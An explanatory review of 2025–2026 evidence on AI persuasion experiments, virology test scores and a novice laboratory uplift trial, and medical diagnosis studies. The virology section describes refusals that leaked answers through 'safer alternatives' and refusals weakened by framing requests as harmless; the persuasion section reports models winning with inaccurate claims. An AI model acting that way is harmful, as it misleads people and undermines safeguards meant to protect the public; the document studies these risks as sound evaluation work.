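The human persuaders in both experiments were ordinary online participants. *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* (2025) used experts and reports that GPT-4 rivalled them, but it compared written messages rather than conversations. It was still unclear whether a model could beat skilled people in a live exchange.

### Four experiments with stronger opponents

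*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments run between October 2025 and May 2026. They included 18,978 conversations in which persuaders tried to win over 6,923 people. All four were preregistered, meaning the researchers filed their plans before collecting the data, which left them less room to pick a flattering analysis afterwards. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, supported the work.

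In the first three experiments, each participant answered three questions about a British policy on a scale from 0 to 100, had a text conversation about it, and answered the questions again. The ten policies included keeping the monarchy, legalising assisted suicide and raising the state pension age. Software assigned each participant at random to a human persuader, an AI persuader or a control chat, in which an AI discussed a neutral, non-political topic. Nobody told the participants whether their partner was a person or an AI. The typical persuasive conversation lasted 14 minutes.

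Researchers need the control chat because ratings can drift when people answer the same questions twice. In an invented example, people who start at 40 average 55 after talking to a persuader, while similar people average 42 after the control chat. The persuasive effect is then 13 points, not 15. Hackenburg and colleagues also adjusted for the policy and for how many conversations the participant had already had, and allowed for some persuaders being better than others.

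AI beat every group of people on this measure.

| Human persuaders | Selection and preparation | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | Members of an online research panel, not selected for skill | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | Winners of a four-round persuasion tournament, which was also their practice | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | World championship debaters who chose their issues, researched them and held about five practice conversations | 4.6 |
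| Professional canvassers | 19 canvassers from a UK fundraising firm, typically with about 10,000 career conversations, who had a week to prepare | 5.9 |

The experts had good reason to try, since they competed for cash bonuses of £1,000. The canvassers also earned £140 an hour, while the participants they were trying to persuade earned about £12. Many human persuaders held several conversations in a row, but their results did not worsen over time, so fatigue probably doesn't explain AI's lead.

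AI's lead over random laypeople was nearly twice its lead over debaters. The canvassers had far more experience than the tournament winners but did no better against AI, perhaps because the skills they had learned are of little use in text conversation.

In the second experiment, the debaters returned with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their past results and see what the AI would have written at important moments. AI still did better. This addresses a common complaint that researchers making such comparisons put much more effort into getting the best out of the model than out of people. The models also had help, as they were instructed to provide a lot of information, the approach that had worked best in earlier research.

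In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. Participants who talked with AI gave an average of almost 15 pence more (14.7 percentage points of the bonus) than those who talked with the canvassers, and AI was more than three times as effective.

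In the first two experiments, fewer participants dropped out after meeting an AI than after meeting a person. This could have skewed the results in AI's favour, because the dropouts may have differed from those who stayed. Hackenburg and colleagues recalculated AI's lead under the assumptions least favourable to AI, and it remained above zero.

### Where the lead came from

The average AI reply was 294 words and arrived immediately, while the average debater's reply was 54 words and took 95 seconds. At that rate, a debater would have needed more than eight and a half minutes to write a reply as long as the AI's.

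To find out how much this mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues held an AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed. Delaying the replies was simple, but the models followed instructions about length only loosely, and some regularly wrote too much or too little. The researchers therefore reset the target every day. If *E* is the average length they wanted, *M* the average so far and *p* the share of the planned data already collected, the new target was

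ℓ = (*E* − *pM*) / (1 − *p*).

Suppose the desired average was 50 words, and the first 40 per cent of the data averaged 60. To bring the final average back to 50, the target for the rest would be (50 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6, or about 43 words.

Under these limits, AI only tied with the coached debaters. This is the best evidence about the source of AI's lead, because the researchers changed the length and speed of the model's replies themselves. But they changed both together, so the result can't show how much each contributed.

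They also used software to count the checkable claims in each conversation and look them up on the web. In the first version of the paper, from June 2026, the limits cut these claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Conditions with more checkable claims were also more persuasive, whether the persuaders were people or AI. After adjusting for the number of claims, they found no clear difference in persuasiveness between people and AI. Participants' ratings fit this account. The limits lowered ratings of the AI's arguments and of how much participants had learned by nearly twice as much as ratings of enjoyment and feeling understood.

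This second body of evidence is weaker than the first because the number of claims could be a proxy for other features of longer messages, such as more examples, direct answers to the reader's objections and signs of effort. Still, the persuasive effect followed the number of checkable claims more closely than the number of accurate ones. Participants seem to have responded more to the amount of apparent evidence than to whether it was true.

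Earlier studies suggest that the amount of text is not the whole explanation. In the quiz run by Liu and colleagues, Claude also wrote more than people did, about 70 words to their 14. But when the researchers analysed several features of the text together, word count no longer clearly explained Claude's lead. The only feature that did was Claude's greater use of words that express great confidence, such as "completely" and "totally". The researchers warn that these words may merely accompany a feature they did not measure. Confidence may also matter more in a quiz with one right answer than in a discussion of the pension age.

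The debates run by Salvi and colleagues help test whether AI's usual advantage in persuasion comes from writing more, because GPT-4 was told to write only one or two sentences at each stage and so wrote less than its human opponents. Without personal facts about its opponent, GPT-4 was about as persuasive as people, as one would expect if the advantage came from volume. With those facts, it was more persuasive than people while still writing less, so volume can't explain that result.

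Volume doesn't obviously explain the donations either. Earlier research had found that conversations packed with information were less effective at moving people to political action, so Hackenburg and colleagues gave the AI the narrower task of describing what a single donation achieves. In the June version of the paper, participants still rated it above the canvassers on six other ways of encouraging people to give, such as helping them make a definite plan, which nobody had told it to use. The researchers did not repeat the donation experiment with a slower, briefer AI, so the source of its lead over the canvassers remains unknown.

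### Whether throughput is a capability

Throughput is the amount of relevant material a persuader can deliver in a given time. If most of AI's lead on policy questions comes from throughput, people can reasonably disagree about whether AI is better at persuasion or just faster at writing.

Some may argue that the AI is just faster than people, and that the experiments measured something closer to typing than to persuasion. They can point to the tie between the AI and coached debaters when both sent messages of similar length at a similar pace. Under those conditions, the AI showed no advantage in choosing arguments or judging its listener. The chat software also restricted people. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep out text written by AI, and human persuaders could not type while they waited for a reply. Outside the experiment, a campaign worker can paste in a paragraph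 prepared earlier. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that these rules may have slowed their human persuaders.

The opposing argument is that filling those 294 words takes wide knowledge and quick composition as well as speed. A faster keyboard would not enable a debater to produce dozens of relevant claims within seconds, each fitted to what the other person had just written. The limits on the AI suppressed the effects of its knowledge and composition along with its speed. People are also slow outside the experiment. Somebody who deploys an AI persuader has no reason to make it wait 95 seconds, and the person at the other end will react to the messages they receive. People do not usually discount an ability because it depends on speed. For example, a player who wins at fast chess by calculating more moves in the time allowed is better at fast chess.

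The second case is stronger because a capability gap concerns only what each side achieves, and AI achieved more in live text chat with strangers. The first case still limits the conclusion, because the experiments do not show that AI understands people better than a good debater does, or that its arguments are better sentence for sentence. The unrestricted comparison is the relevant one for assessing how a chatbot could affect public opinion, since anybody using one would use it without restrictions. The tie is the relevant result for judging whether AI has learned something about persuasion that people could learn from it.

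Better experiments could settle part of the disagreement. If people who could paste prepared answers were as persuasive as an unrestricted AI, most of the AI's lead would have come from typing speed. Speech would be another good test. People talk much faster than they type, and no listener can take in 294 words at once, so throughput should give AI less of an advantage. But AI might be just as good at other parts of spoken persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues list speech and video among the questions for future research.

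### What the listener notices

In these experiments, participants found the AI more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than the professional canvassers, and the AI was also more persuasive. A person could easily mistake a warm, interesting conversation for a sign that nobody was trying to persuade them.

Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. Hackenburg and colleagues compared how much people felt they had been lied to with how inaccurate the persuader's claims were, and found a correlation of 0.05. A correlation of 1 would mean that suspicion rose in exact step with inaccuracy, and 0 would mean no such relationship. At 0.05, inaccuracy accounts for about a quarter of 1 per cent of the variation in how suspicious people felt. Software did the fact-checking, and measurement errors tend to weaken a correlation, so the true relationship may be somewhat stronger, but it would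 have to be much stronger for people to be able to rely on their suspicions.

A few of the models made more accurate claims on average than the human persuaders, but others made far less accurate ones. An earlier study in *Science*, also led by Hackenburg, found that the most persuasive arguments tended to be the least accurate, according to LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* (2025). In one case described in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, GPT-4o's accuracy dropped from roughly 80 to 60 per cent when researchers told it to deliver facts instead of using tactics such as storytelling.

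People can resist persuasion better when they know the answer. In Liu and colleagues' quiz, some participants remained at least 80 per cent confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one. Their compliance with Claude then fell from 72.6 to 60.5 per cent. Claude's lead over human persuaders also shrank by about a point with each question, from around 13 points at the start. Even so, over the whole quiz, participants were right 55 per cent of the time on questions where Claude argued for the wrong answer, compared with 70 per cent for people who took the quiz alone. In a chat about immigration or pensions, few people know the relevant figures well enough to catch a false one, and they aren't shown the correct figures afterwards.

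Telling people that they are dealing with AI may not protect them from being persuaded. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) state their finding in their title, *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*. Recognising the AI did not make people more resistant in the debates of Salvi and colleagues either. Participants recognised GPT-4 about three times in four, and those who thought their opponent was an AI moved further towards its position than those who thought it was a person. The belief may not have caused this, since people may have guessed that an opponent was an AI because its arguments were good.

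### Persuasion outside the experiments

The effects faded. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues invited everyone back to answer the same questions, typically five to ten months after the conversations about policy. AI's average effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, so AI kept a larger share of its effect. When participants received a new £1 bonus, the effect on donations was no longer detectable. The researchers had not preregistered this follow-up, so it deserves less weight than the main results, but such a large decline is hard to dismiss. Even a change of opinion that lasts only a week can matter if there is an election that week.

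Other conversations with AI have had more lasting results. Liu and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Costello and colleagues in which talking with GPT-4 durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories. The experiments don't show what happens when someone talks to the same chatbot every day, which could renew the effect or make people tired of it.

Participants in the experiments were paid to read and reply, and people who would never sign up for such a conversation may react differently. The human persuaders were strangers to the participants, and AI's lead over them may not extend to people the listener already trusts, such as a friend or family doctor. Experienced salespeople, negotiators and politicians might also have done better than the groups tested.

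Getting people into the conversation may be the largest obstacle. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, calls the experiments "easy-mode persuasion" and looks for signs of their results in the 2026 American midterm elections. A few campaigns used chatbots to text voters. One reported that 1.7 per cent of the voters it targeted replied, and that 10 to 20 per cent of those kept going for an hour or more. Even if every reply had led to the full 12.9-point effect, the average shift across all targeted voters would have been about 0.2 points. Human persuaders with an effect of 7.3 points would match that if 3 per cent of voters talked to them. AI's advantage per conversation could therefore be offset if people were slightly more willing to answer a person.

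There is some reason to expect such reluctance. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) reports an experiment with 3,600 people in the US and the UK on how people judge the prospect of a campaign contacting them through a chatbot. It warns that automated persuasion may face "significant exposure limits" if people view it negatively.

The rest of Tadepalli's evidence is less convincing. He notes that Republicans bought about 90 per cent of the AI-generated advertising and then did worse than the polls had predicted. But polls can be wrong for many reasons, and advertising doesn't test persuasion in conversation. He also cites OpenAI's first report on covert foreign campaigns that used its models, in which none of the five campaigns gained much of an audience. That report covers the models of 2024, and it too is mostly about posts that few people read. The low reply rate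 is the better argument because it shows where persuasion failed.

That step is missing when people open a chatbot themselves to ask about a candidate or a policy. Like the participants in the experiments, they have already chosen to talk and read long answers, and they are unlikely to be on guard against a persuader. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that AI companies could tilt public debates by choosing which positions their models argue for. Their experiments did not test whether any company does this, and a user who saw only their own conversation would struggle to notice it.

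## Virology: expert-level test scores and a laboratory trial with novices

In the persuasion experiments, the model could do the whole task by writing, but in laboratory biology it can only give advice that a person must carry out. Researchers have therefore measured separately how well models answer questions about laboratory problems and how much they help people with very little laboratory experience. Models now outscore specialists on the questions, but in the largest laboratory trial so far, novices with models finished the main tasks no more often than novices with only the internet.

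Virology is dual-use, meaning the same knowledge can help someone develop a vaccine or misuse a virus. People may be too alarmed if they see only the test scores, or too reassured if they see only the trial.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

A widely used test of this kind is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a set of 322 problems from laboratory work. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on preventing pandemics, describes how it built the test in *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*. Each question describes an experiment and asks what went wrong or what to do next, and two-thirds of the questions include a picture. Sixty-eight experts contributed more than 500 questions from their own experience. Other experts reviewed them without knowing who had written them, and SecureBio removed any that non-experts could answer by searching the web. It also left out material it judged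 too hazardous. The remaining techniques are used daily in legitimate research.

Virologists answered questions chosen to match the areas they considered their strongest, and averaged 22.1 per cent. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8 per cent in 2025. When SecureBio compared o3 with each virologist on the questions that person had answered, o3 did better than 94 per cent of the virologists. The first model to beat the median virologist, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, had come out in February 2024, more than a year before SecureBio published the result.

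Specialists averaged only 22.1 per cent on questions in their own field, but the marking is strict. According to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a study that also used the VCT, test-takers see between four and ten statements and must pick out every correct one. Experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could consult anything except language models and colleagues.

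All-or-nothing marking exaggerates small differences in accuracy. In a hypothetical question with six statements, a virologist who judges each statement correctly 78 per cent of the time would get the whole question right about 23 per cent of the time (0.78⁶), assuming errors are independent. A model that judges each statement correctly 87 per cent of the time would get it right about 43 per cent of the time (0.87⁶). The model is better, but calling it "twice as good as an expert" would overstate its lead, because its score is nearly double hers while its accuracy on each statement is only nine percentage points higher.

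In April 2026, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with the filters for biological content switched off. The model scored 52.0 per cent, higher than every expert who had taken the test. Only one earlier model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had outscored all the experts.

Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* puts the number of experts at three dozen. If a model beats 36 people drawn at random from a profession, up to about 8 per cent of that profession could still be better than the model, at 95 per cent confidence. Virologists who agree to sit a test are not a random sample, and each answered only some of the questions, so the result shows little more than that the model did better than every expert tested. The newspaper also reports scores of 55 to 61 per cent for the latest models, higher than SecureBio's 52.0 per cent. Its numbers may come from newer models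 or a different version of the test. SecureBio's figure is safer to use because SecureBio describes how it obtained it.

### What agreement with experts measures

The VCT's answer key records what a few virologists agreed was the right way to solve each problem, so a score measures how often a test-taker agrees with that small group. This helps explain why individual experts, who work alone, do so badly.

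A group's answer can be much better than its members' individual answers. If fifteen people each have a 60 per cent chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 79 per cent of the time. SecureBio thinks something similar explains the models' lead. Models are trained on papers, patents and forum posts by many specialists, and they seem to be good at giving the advice that the field as a whole would give. A model could therefore beat nearly every individual virologist without understanding more than virologists collectively do.

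This is still extremely useful to somebody with a failed experiment. Researchers who get stuck usually ask several colleagues, each of whom knows one technique well, and a model that approximates their joint opinion gives much the same help in seconds. But agreement with the experts becomes a worse measure as models improve. SecureBio has noticed a few cases in which models consistently disagree with the answer key. Either the models or the experts share an error in those cases, and the models lose marks either way. Nobody knows what a perfect virologist would score, so GPT-5.5's 52.0 per cent doesn't mean that it gives bad advice about half the time.

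The VCT also presents a well-described problem, but a beginner in a laboratory may not know which details matter, or even that the experiment has failed. SecureBio partly accepts this but replies that tutorials, manuals and the models themselves can bring beginners to the point where they need expert advice. This is plausible, but no written test can establish whether it is true.

After the test, SecureBio asked some of the participating virologists whether a model this good would make them more productive. Almost all expected large gains, but all said they did not currently use language models in their work. If specialists weren't using the models, they had little chance to notice that the models had overtaken them on these questions, and someone who uses a chatbot to draft emails would have even less chance.

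### How refusals lower a score

A refusal normally scores zero, so a model that declines many questions can get a low score even if it knows the answers. For its report on GPT-5.5, SecureBio supplemented the VCT with a set of questions about pathogens that experts consider especially open to misuse. GPT-5.5 scored 64.7 per cent on this set and refused almost nothing. Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90 per cent of the questions and GPT-5.4 refused 35 per cent, but both did better than GPT-5.5 on the questions they answered.

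A model that could answer 70 per cent of the questions correctly but refuses nine out of ten would score about 7 per cent if refusals count as zero. Many people with no training might score higher. Yet anyone who found a wording that the model accepted could get correct answers to 70 per cent of the questions.

SecureBio therefore also reports scores for answered questions only. Refusals are not random, so the answered questions may be easier than the rest, and few remain when a model refuses 90 per cent of them. The corrected score for Opus 4 suggests considerable knowledge but doesn't establish how much. Testing a version without safeguards is a better method. SecureBio partly did this with GPT-5.5, which it tested without an external filter but with its trained refusals still in place.

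The report also documents refusals that gave the answer away, so a refusal doesn't show that the model withheld the information. In a series of computer-based protein design tasks, GPT-5.5 often stated that it could not help, then offered a safer alternative that satisfied much of the original request. In one task it refused in every run and still scored points. In another, it declined to recommend a tool for the stated purpose but listed several tools that the marking scheme counted as correct.

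Three of SecureBio's biologists also spent about 22 hours talking with the model. It usually kept to general ideas and withheld practical instructions. The biologists thought this would limit its value to novices, but they were less sure about experienced people, who can do a lot with a good research direction. Presenting a request as harmless sometimes weakened the model's refusals, and SecureBio did not systematically test how well they would hold up against a determined user.

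### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of uplift in a biology laboratory. The trial recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Between June and August 2025, the participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. The tasks used harmless materials and represented the stages of producing a virus from its genetic sequence.

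An independent statistician randomly assigned the participants to two groups. Both could use the internet, but only one group, with 77 of the 153 participants, could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety filters turned off. Everyone first had four hours of training in how to use a language model. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

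The main measure, registered in advance, was how many people completed all three tasks in the core sequence. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). The one-person difference is no evidence that the models hindered people, and only weak evidence that they didn't help.

The weakness comes from low statistical power, which is the chance of detecting an effect of a given size if it exists. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the model group to finish, and 150 people would have been enough to detect a difference of that size. But the tasks were much harder than the pilots had suggested. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised completion from 6.6 to about 12 per cent.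 It would have missed a tripling of the odds roughly one time in four.

Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in one statistical model that allowed for differences in task difficulty and participants' skill. They estimated that a participant with language models was 1.42 times as likely to complete a typical task of this kind. The 95 per cent credible interval, the range that contains the true figure with 95 per cent probability if the statistical model is right, ran from 0.74 to 2.62. If 20 per cent of people complete a task with the internet alone, the best estimate is that 28 per cent would complete it with language models, but anything from 15 to 52 per cent is compatible with the data. The analysis gave an 85.5 per cent probability that language models helped at all. It was devised after the trial, so it deserves less confidence than a planned test would.

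Partial progress showed the same pattern. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, the completion rate was higher in the model group than in the internet group. The probability that models helped people get further ranged from 81 to 96 per cent, depending on the task. The clearest benefit was in growing cells, where 68.8 per cent of the model group and 55.3 per cent of the internet group succeeded. That difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance, but met it when the researchers counted only people who had attended nearly every session. They tested several tasks without correcting for the number of tests, so one result near the threshold isn't surprising. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, describes the overall pattern as a positive trend that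 did not reach significance. That seems right. The models probably helped modestly, and the trial is stronger evidence against a dramatic effect on the average task than against a smaller, useful one.

Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with access to the models came to think them less useful, while those without access became more convinced that the models would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Daily use therefore corrected some of the novices' enthusiasm, and the participants without access overrated the help they were missing. But the disappointed users may have overcorrected, since they had on the whole got slightly further than the other group and could not see this from their own work.

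### Novices at a computer

In the study by Zhang and colleagues, novices worked with similar models but did no laboratory work. Participants worked on eight sets of biology questions and computer tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without a science background alternated between having models and having only the internet. Another 47 people, who had programming experience, usually did one task each under one of these two conditions.

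Accuracy rose from about 5 per cent without models to over 17 per cent with them. Zhang and colleagues describe this as "4.16× more accurate", and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, repeats the phrase. But 4.16 is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of being right (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) with and without models. Accuracy itself was about three and a half times as high with models, which is still a large effect and much clearer than any in the laboratory trial.

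On the VCT, a test written by virologists, novices from fields such as English and philosophy scored 5.1 per cent with the internet and 27.7 per cent with models. Zhang and colleagues give a slightly lower score, 22.2 per cent, for practising virologists. Only ten people were in the group that used models, so one or two unusually diligent participants could have affected the result, but a fivefold increase is too large to attribute to that alone.

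The models usually did better without the novices. On a test of general laboratory methods, they scored 49.2 per cent alone, while novices who used them scored 25.3 per cent, less than experts. Some novices evidently rejected good answers, and people who deferred more to the models tended to do better. Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, was one exception. Novices with models scored 27.8 per cent on it and the best model alone scored 21.1, so a person can sometimes add something. The problem of people getting worse results with a model than it gets alone also arises when members of the public ask about their symptoms, as in the randomized study *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026).

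Participants were far too confident in their answers, though less so when they had models. Novices who said they were completely certain were right about 45 per cent of the time with models and about 35 per cent without them.

Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6 per cent of participants with models gave no sign of difficulty getting past safeguards, and conclude that current safeguards hardly hinder dangerous use. The figure can't support so strong a conclusion, because a participant who never mentions a safeguard may have overcome it easily or may have asked for nothing that triggered it. Developers have reason to let models answer questions about standard techniques, even those with possible dangerous uses. To measure how well safeguards work, researchers would have to record what participants asked and which requests the models declined.

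### Wrong advice or unskilled hands

Novices with language models outscored experts on a written test in one study, but in the other they did no better at laboratory work than novices without them, even though both studies used some of the same 2025 models. One popular explanation is tacit knowledge, know-how that people acquire by practice and can't easily put into words. Olvera argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that instructions have been available for decades and that biologists learn the rest as apprentices do, by watching someone skilled and failing many times under supervision. Handling tiny amounts of liquid, for example, takes a feel that no text can supply. If a lack of tacit knowledge is the main barrier, better answers from a chatbot will not help novices much.

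The trial supports this account less than one might expect. More than half of the internet group managed to grow cells, far more than the researchers had anticipated, even though the task was thought to be hard for beginners because it requires careful handling and trained observation. These participants had evidently gained considerable practical skill in eight weeks without a teacher, perhaps with the help of the videos.

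*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), an analysis by SecureBio and the research institute RAND, found another cause. It re-examined the model group's conversations and laboratory notebooks for one task that few people had completed. Before the practical work, participants had to make some choices that they could work out entirely at a computer. According to the original records, 56 people had requested the right materials and only 12 of them finished. That 21 per cent success rate at the bench looks like a failure of hands-on skill.

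But many of the 56 had requested a mixture of right and wrong materials. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 had used workable materials in their last attempt, and 12 of those 29 (41 per cent) succeeded. A large share of the failures therefore happened while people were choosing materials, before manual skill mattered. One would expect a language model to be most useful at that stage, but the models had often given incorrect advice. Joe Torres, a senior author of the trial, told the Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

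If all 60 people who requested any materials had made workable choices and succeeded at the same rate as the 29 who did, about 25 would have finished the task, twice as many as did. That is probably too optimistic, since those 29 may also have been more careful at the bench. Rodriguez and colleagues accept that nobody can tell how the others would have done with better advice. Still, their finding changes what the trial implies about later models, because a new model can give better advice even though it doesn't improve novices' practice at the bench. They report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. No trial has yet tested how novices do when they follow the newer models' advice.

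How people used the models may also explain some of the shortfall. Forty per cent of the model group never uploaded a picture, although the VCT results suggest that models can interpret pictures of failed experiments. More practice with the models might help, but Hong and colleagues found no sign that heavier users, or people who uploaded more pictures, did better at growing cells. Novices may not know what to ask or be able to recognise a wrong answer. Experts can do both, which is one reason that a trial with novices provides little evidence about what a trained biologist could gain.

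### Alarm from scores and reassurance from the trial

Anyone who had predicted the trial's result from the test scores alone would have been too alarmed. In a forecasting study run alongside the trial, specialists and people with strong records in prediction expected 27 per cent of the model group and 12 per cent of the internet group to finish the core sequence. The actual figures were 5.2 and 6.6 per cent. METR (2026), a group that tests what AI models can do, published the reflections of Luca Righetti, another senior author of the trial. He writes that the result led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat. They were right to do so, because the forecasters had overestimated both what novices could do and what the models added.

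The trial also left out practical obstacles to misuse. Participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the stages into a single project, and the organisers simplified some tasks. People who treat a VCT score as a measure of danger overlook these obstacles.

Other features of the trial suggest that the risk is higher than it measured. Participants could not study at home or ask anyone for help, and they stopped after eight weeks, limits that a determined person would not face. The models were from mid-2025, and developers released four new leading models while the trial was running. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. The trial does not prove that chatbots can't help a novice in the laboratory, because its main result could easily have missed a doubling of the odds and, as of late 2026, developers have replaced the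 models it tested.

Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, go further, arguing that biosecurity professionals risk relying too much on inexperience as a protection. They draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, but Olvera's argument also rests on biologists' experience, so seniority won't settle the disagreement. Many beginners succeeded at growing cells, which supports Jia and colleagues. But very few completed the whole sequence, which supports Olvera, though the wrong advice accounts for some of the failures.

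Evidence from 2026 models is still limited. Anthropic's system card (its testing report) for Claude Mythos Preview describes trials in which biologists with doctorates planned virology work on paper. They did significantly better with models than with the internet alone, but even their best plans were not fully workable. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, describes a small trial in which novices wrote plans with the help of either Beam or an existing model, Kimi K3. The trial tested whether releasing Beam would add to the existing risk, so it can't show how much either model helps compared with the internet. The result was not statistically significant, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. Reflection says its own laboratory trials are at an early stage. No completed laboratory trial of novices with 2026 models appears to have been published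 by early November 2026.

Developers usually have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, too little time for a trial like that of Hong and colleagues, which occupied four people for more than a year. The trial cost $1.9 million, but METR considers money less of an obstacle than finding people able to run such trials. Righetti proposes running one about every six months, covering several models at once, and using the results to check whether the quicker written tests still predict anything. When rating a model's risk, developers could once treat a score below the experts' on those tests as a sign that the risk was low. They can no longer use the VCT this way, and the one large trial that could replace it tested models from summer 2025. Current models probably help novices more than Hong and colleagues measured, but the trial has not been repeated, so nobody knows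 how much more.

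## Medical advice: models alone and models in the hands of patients

In the laboratory trial with novices, wrong answers from the models caused some of the failures. Patients who ask a chatbot about their symptoms face a further problem, because they may end up no better informed even when the model could name the right illness. Models now do very well working alone from a doctor's notes, but people who have to describe the symptoms themselves benefit much less from that ability.

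### Models against doctors

A differential diagnosis is a list of the conditions that might explain a patient's symptoms. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024) compared doctors with OpenAI's o1 models on these lists and other kinds of medical reasoning. The o1 models were early reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer.

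Most of the experiments used written cases. On 20 teaching cases, two doctors marked how well each answer set out its reasoning. The preview version of o1 got full marks on 78 of 80 answers, compared with 28 for fully trained doctors and 16 for trainees. On five cases about what to do next for a patient, the model had a median score of 86 per cent and doctors using conventional resources had 34 per cent.

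Brodeur and colleagues' results are less uniform than their claim of superhuman performance in every experiment. On six older diagnostic cases, the model scored about 20 points higher than doctors, but with so few cases the difference was not statistically significant. The model also did not include significantly more of the "cannot-miss" diagnoses, those most dangerous to overlook. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) treats this as a reason not to let models decide alone how urgently a patient needs care. The final version of Brodeur and colleagues' paper appeared in *Science* in April 2026, and its title, as listed by epocrates, a medical reference service, no longer contains the word "superhuman".

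The most realistic experiment used the records of 79 emergency patients at a Boston hospital. o1 and two experienced doctors each listed possible diagnoses at three points in each case, and two other doctors rated the lists without knowing who had written them. On the patient's arrival, when the records contained the least information, o1 was right or very close in 52 cases and the two doctors in 43 and 38. By the time of admission, o1 was right or very close in 63 cases and the doctors in 60 and 54. The *Science* version shows the same pattern, with 76 cases and slightly different percentages.

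This is good evidence that o1 read these records better than these two doctors. But two doctors are too few to represent the profession, and neither they nor the model had to treat anyone. Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, objected to a press release's reference to emergency room decisions, because the task was to give a second opinion. Brodeur himself told Fortune (2026) that AI tends to suggest unnecessary tests, which can do more harm than good.

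### Why an earlier review favoured the doctors

*A systematic review and meta-analysis of diagnostic performance comparison* (Takita, Kabata and colleagues, 2025) pooled 83 studies published up to June 2024 and found a less favourable result for the models. Expert doctors were 15.8 percentage points more accurate than the models. Non-experts, meaning doctors still in training rather than members of the public, were only 0.6 points more accurate. That near-tie is uncertain, because the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a 14.5-point lead for the models to a 15.7-point lead for the trainees.

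Much of the disagreement between the review and Brodeur and colleagues probably arises because they covered different models. Fifty-four of the pooled studies tested GPT-4 and 40 tested the older GPT-3.5, while o1-preview came out three months after the review's search ended. On the cases about what to do next, GPT-4 scored 42 per cent, less than half of o1-preview's score.

Models can do well on real hospital records as well as on tidy written cases. Takita and colleagues cite a study in which models given detailed records did significantly worse than doctors. But that study tested Llama 2 and several other models that were weak even by the standards of 2024, and o1 later did better than doctors on real records. Working from records is still easier than questioning a real patient, because a nurse or doctor has already asked the questions and written down the answers.

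The comparison groups also differed. Only 17 of the 83 studies included doctors, and ten of those were in radiology or eye medicine, where an experienced specialist is likely to be harder to beat than a generalist facing an unfamiliar case. Measured accuracy also depends on whether a study accepts the right diagnosis anywhere in a model's list or only as its first choice. o1-preview listed the right diagnosis in 78 per cent of 143 difficult cases from a medical journal, but put it first in only 52 per cent.

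Takita and colleagues rated 76 per cent of the studies at high risk of bias, often because they had few cases or because the cases might have been in the training data. *In the search for the perfect prompt in medical AI queries* adds that most of the studies did not report their prompts in a standard way, so readers can't tell how much weak prompts lowered the scores. The Takita review is a fair summary of the models of 2023 and early 2024, but a poor guide to those of 2026.

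Newer models still have weaknesses, though. epocrates' *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning, despite strong final answers* (2026) summarises a test of 21 models that did relatively well at final diagnosis but consistently struggled with differential diagnosis.

### Doctors with a model beside them

Even trained users can gain little from a model that performs well alone. In earlier results that Brodeur and colleagues reuse, GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92 per cent on the six older diagnostic cases. Doctors who could consult it scored 76 per cent, and doctors who could not scored 74.

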